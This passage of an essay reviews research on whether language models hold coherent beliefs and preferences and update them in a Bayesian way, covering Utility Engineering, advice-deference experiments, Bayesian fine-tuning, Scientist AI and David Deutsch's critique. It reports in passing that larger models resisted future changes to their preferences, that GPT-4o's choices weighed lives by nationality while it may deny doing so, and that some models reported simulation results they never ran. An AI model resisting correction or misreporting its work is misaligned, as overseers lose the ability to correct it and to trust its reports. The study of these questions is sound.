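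Filbry and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026, both across separate chats and within a single chat. Across separate chats, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

The researchers conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but have no set of beliefs that persists across chats. The single-chat result is weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than it may seem, because the model can read its first figure and choose the second to match. For example, it could give an event a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening in one chat, then 40% and 60% in another. Each pair of figures would be coherent even though the model had no settled view about the event.

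This matters for systems that combine many separate calls to a model. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), separate components estimated each party's chance of winning the election for governor of New York at 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. For a question about how many health emergencies the World Health Organization would declare, the estimates added up to only 71%.

Detecting such contradictions is much easier than correcting them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 point at 40%, and by at least 5 points at 50%. At least one figure must be wrong, because every win by at least 5 points is also a win by at least 1. Changing both to 45% would remove the contradiction but could make the better forecast worse. To find out which figure is wrong, someone has to examine the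 evidence and reasoning behind each, which is closer to what Popper had in mind.

### Preferences that form a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and combined the answers.

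The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes that the researchers sampled, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Numerical scores for the outcomes, called utilities, also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

The method can make preferences look more settled than they are. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combined both orders. The method would treat this as indifference, even though the model reversed its choice whenever the order changed. Because the model has to choose, it also can't say that it has no preference or that the two outcomes aren't comparable.

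Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility just over 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utility rankings are linked to models' answers to open questions, but the models still often chose an option other than the one they ranked highest.

Even perfectly consistent preferences could be objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that, when asked directly, the model may deny favoring one country's people over another's. A test that looks only for cycles in the model's choices would miss the contradiction between those choices and its stated principle. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the researchers calculated it by fitting a curve to choices involving different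 numbers of people.

Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences. This result came from the same forced choices, so it doesn't establish that the models would resist retraining. But it illustrates how a system could become more coherent without becoming more open to correction.

### Attachment to an answer and deference to others

Coherence also has a standard for changing beliefs, called Bayesian updating. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies each probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

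*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this ideal. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. A second prompt gave it advice from an invented model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

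They also showed Gemma its first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest. This would be impossible with people, who remember what they said, but Gemma's only record of its answer is the text in its context.

When Gemma could see its earlier answer and the advice was blank, it never changed that answer. Its confidence was also 21 percentage points too high on average, although it had received no new information. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, and it corrected the error about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

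Opposing advice had the opposite effect. Gemma switched in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 39% when it was visible. If *c* is the model's initial confidence and *r* is the adviser's accuracy, its confidence after opposing advice should be

$$c' = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)r}$$

A model that is 80% confident should therefore drop to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, but it should keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma switched much too readily when its answer was hidden:

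| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Confidence below which a Bayesian would switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because advice that is right half the time on a two-option question contains no information. Overall, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. When Gemma saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its confidence was only 9 points too high on average, because the two biases partly cancelled. A test that used only this condition would have made Gemma's reasoning look much better than it was.

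The Bayesian ideal is only approximate here, because it treats the adviser's errors as independent of Gemma's. According to the prompt, both models had learned from the same data, so they might make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can't explain switching in response to advice that is no better than chance. Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva report in a later journal version that both biases occur in several models and on reasoning tasks.

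Neither bias is acceptable by Popper's standard, but the experiment doesn't fully test whether the model meets it. The advice included no reasons, so the model had nothing to evaluate except the adviser's record. A better test would give the model both sound and faulty objections, and measure whether it changes its answer only for the sound ones.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models whether a conclusion follows from some premises, then changing a premise and asking again. Qwen3-1.7B was right 67% of the time before the change and 47% after. In one set of problems, the change removed a necessary premise, so the model should have dropped its conclusion. The larger Qwen3-4B was never right on these, while Phi-4-mini, another small model, was right on 67%. The models and samples are small, but the results illustrate that a model can solve a problem correctly and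 still fail to revise its answer when the reason for it is removed.

Models may also hold their positions more firmly when they have to defend them. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so two high ratings can't both be justified. As the title indicates, both sides tended to expect victory.

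### What reasoning and tools change

Newer models can revise probabilities much more accurately when they have space to work through a problem. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes with made-up names, so that models couldn't rely on facts from training. They gave each model eight possible classes, their initial probabilities and the exact chances of different experimental results. The model chose experiments and revised its probabilities after each result.

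Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly. On average, their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance. Their few mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

A harder version required a computer simulation. Models that could not run code recognised this, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal. So some apparently irrational updating comes from a lack of computing time or tools, which developers can supply.

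Results in less tidy settings are mixed. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with up to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models did better but only occasionally matched the Bayesian answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B at first changed its beliefs by about the right amount but later changed them too little. In early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal states followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

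### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Developers could try to train models to update their beliefs correctly instead of relying on long reasoning. Qiu and coauthors tested this on a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. Flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The model isn't told how much the user cares about each of these, but after each round it sees which flight the user prefers.

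The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the flights the user actually preferred and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which knew no more about the user than the model did and was sometimes wrong. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested the models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the flights the user preferred. The original model's agreement was near the one third expected by chance.

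Correct answers make worse training material than the Bayesian's recommendations, probably because nobody could work out the user's preferences in the early rounds, so the correct answer was partly a matter of luck. The Bayesian's recommendation depended only on evidence the model had also seen, so the model could learn how to get from the evidence to the recommendation. The same idea might help with factual questions, because training a model to state facts it has no way to know could teach it to guess.

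Measuring agreement with the Bayesian favors the copy trained to imitate it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Probes recovered the Bayesian's beliefs about the user more accurately from the trained copy. Changing that copy's internal beliefs partly changed its recommendations, and transferring them into the other copy made the other copy's recommendations more Bayesian. The trained copy had therefore learned more than which flights to name, at least for this task.

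According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the gains from Bayesian training carried over to new tasks, and other researchers have improved coherence by training models on the consistency of their own answers. A model can score high on consistency without learning anything by assigning 50% to every forecast, so such training has to guard against this.

### Written principles and Scientist AI

Companies also use written descriptions of good character to try to shape how models reason. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution include instructions to be honest and to express uncertainty. These documents describe what the developers want. To measure their effect, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with the document and one without, and compare how they respond to evidence and criticism.

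Instructions alone did not make models fully Bayesian in the one related case that researchers have measured. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating by default, but still deviated from it when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Training on a written principle may work better than mentioning it in a prompt, but that would have to be tested separately.

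Yoshua Bengio and coauthors propose a larger redesign in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable different explanations are and use those estimates to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. To keep it from becoming an agent, its developers would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. Nobody has shown that a system built this way would be more accurate or easier to correct than current ones.

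A system that averages over explanations relies on the law of total probability. One test of ordinary models checks whether their answers obey this law, which bears on whether such a system could work. If there is a 40% chance of a storm, and a bridge has an 80% chance of closing in a storm and a 10% chance otherwise, then its overall chance of closing is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. A model that gives those three probabilities but answers 50% when asked directly for the overall chance contradicts itself by 12 percentage points.

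*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven commercial models for this kind of contradiction. Two were within about 2 points of consistency on average. Others had larger inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, so averaging more samples wouldn't remove them. The errors also varied from question to question, so no fixed correction could remove them. A Scientist AI that used such judgments would inherit the errors. The result for the two best models is encouraging, but a system could be consistent and still consider only bad explanations.

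### Deutsch's objection to training on rewards

The physicist David Deutsch argues that none of these methods would produce a system that understands. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he says Bayesian updating can adjust or choose among existing guesses, but can't create a new one. This limit applies to the protein experiment, where the researchers supplied all eight classes, and to the flight task, which had a fixed list of possible preferences.

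Deutsch has a separate objection to rewards. Programmers improve a chess engine by narrowing its search to moves that are likely to lead to a fixed goal. Deutsch accepts that the search for understanding is also a search through possible ideas, but says it has no fixed goal, because there is "no criterion of truth, nor of probable truth" that could serve as one. In his view, people invent their objectives along the way and change them in response to criticism. A developer who rewards a program for meeting a predetermined test therefore excludes some of the ideas it might need. He concludes that developers will have to give up this technique to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as creatively as people do.

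Deutsch thinks AGI must be possible, according to Walker's summary in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, because of computational universality, the principle that one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation another can. So he doesn't claim that only brains can think, and in the same conversation he calls himself a computer program. His argument is also consistent with rewards reducing hallucinations, since whether a birthday is correct is the kind of fixed test he thinks rewards are suited to.

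Deutsch's own account of human evolution provides the best reply. He says that evolution favored early humans who could preserve their culture, and that innovation brought almost no benefit for hundreds of thousands of years. Yet the result was people who could invent physics. If selection for one narrow ability produced minds that choose their own goals, training on rewards might do the same. Deutsch objects that evolving an AGI in a virtual environment would cause vast suffering and might produce a culture that never changes, but neither objection shows that it couldn't work.

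He answers that copying complex behavior already requires creativity. An apprentice who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood has to guess what the groove is for. Evolution therefore rewarded a task that couldn't be done without creating explanations. The disagreement is then about whether the tasks developers reward also require creating explanations, or whether models can do them by recombining ones people have already written.

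His point about Bayesian updating is correct, but it counts less against language models because they can propose hypotheses for a separate procedure to evaluate. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, in which the model listed possible animals itself and revised the list as it received answers. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* similarly suggests that good inference involves checking vast numbers of explanations and discarding most of them early. But every animal in Twenty Questions already had a name, so the game doesn't test whether a model can come up with an idea that nobody has had.

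To test whether a model reasons and revises its beliefs rationally, researchers could train it only on text written before a major discovery, then give it the measurements that puzzled scientists at the time. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1905 could receive data on how light knocks electrons out of metal, which Einstein explained that year. The researchers would check whether the model proposed an explanation that was absent from the training text, made a prediction that could prove the explanation wrong, and abandoned the explanation if the prediction failed. They would also have to avoid hinting at the answer in their prompts or rewards.

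If a model trained on rewards succeeded at this across several discoveries, Deutsch's claim would be very hard to maintain. If models kept failing at it while improving at problems with known answers, his claim would become more plausible, although training with different rewards might still succeed. Deutsch proposes no such test. He expects to recognize an AGI when he sees one, and thinks that testing during its development could be counterproductive. This is awkward for a follower of Popper, who wanted people to say in advance what would prove them wrong.
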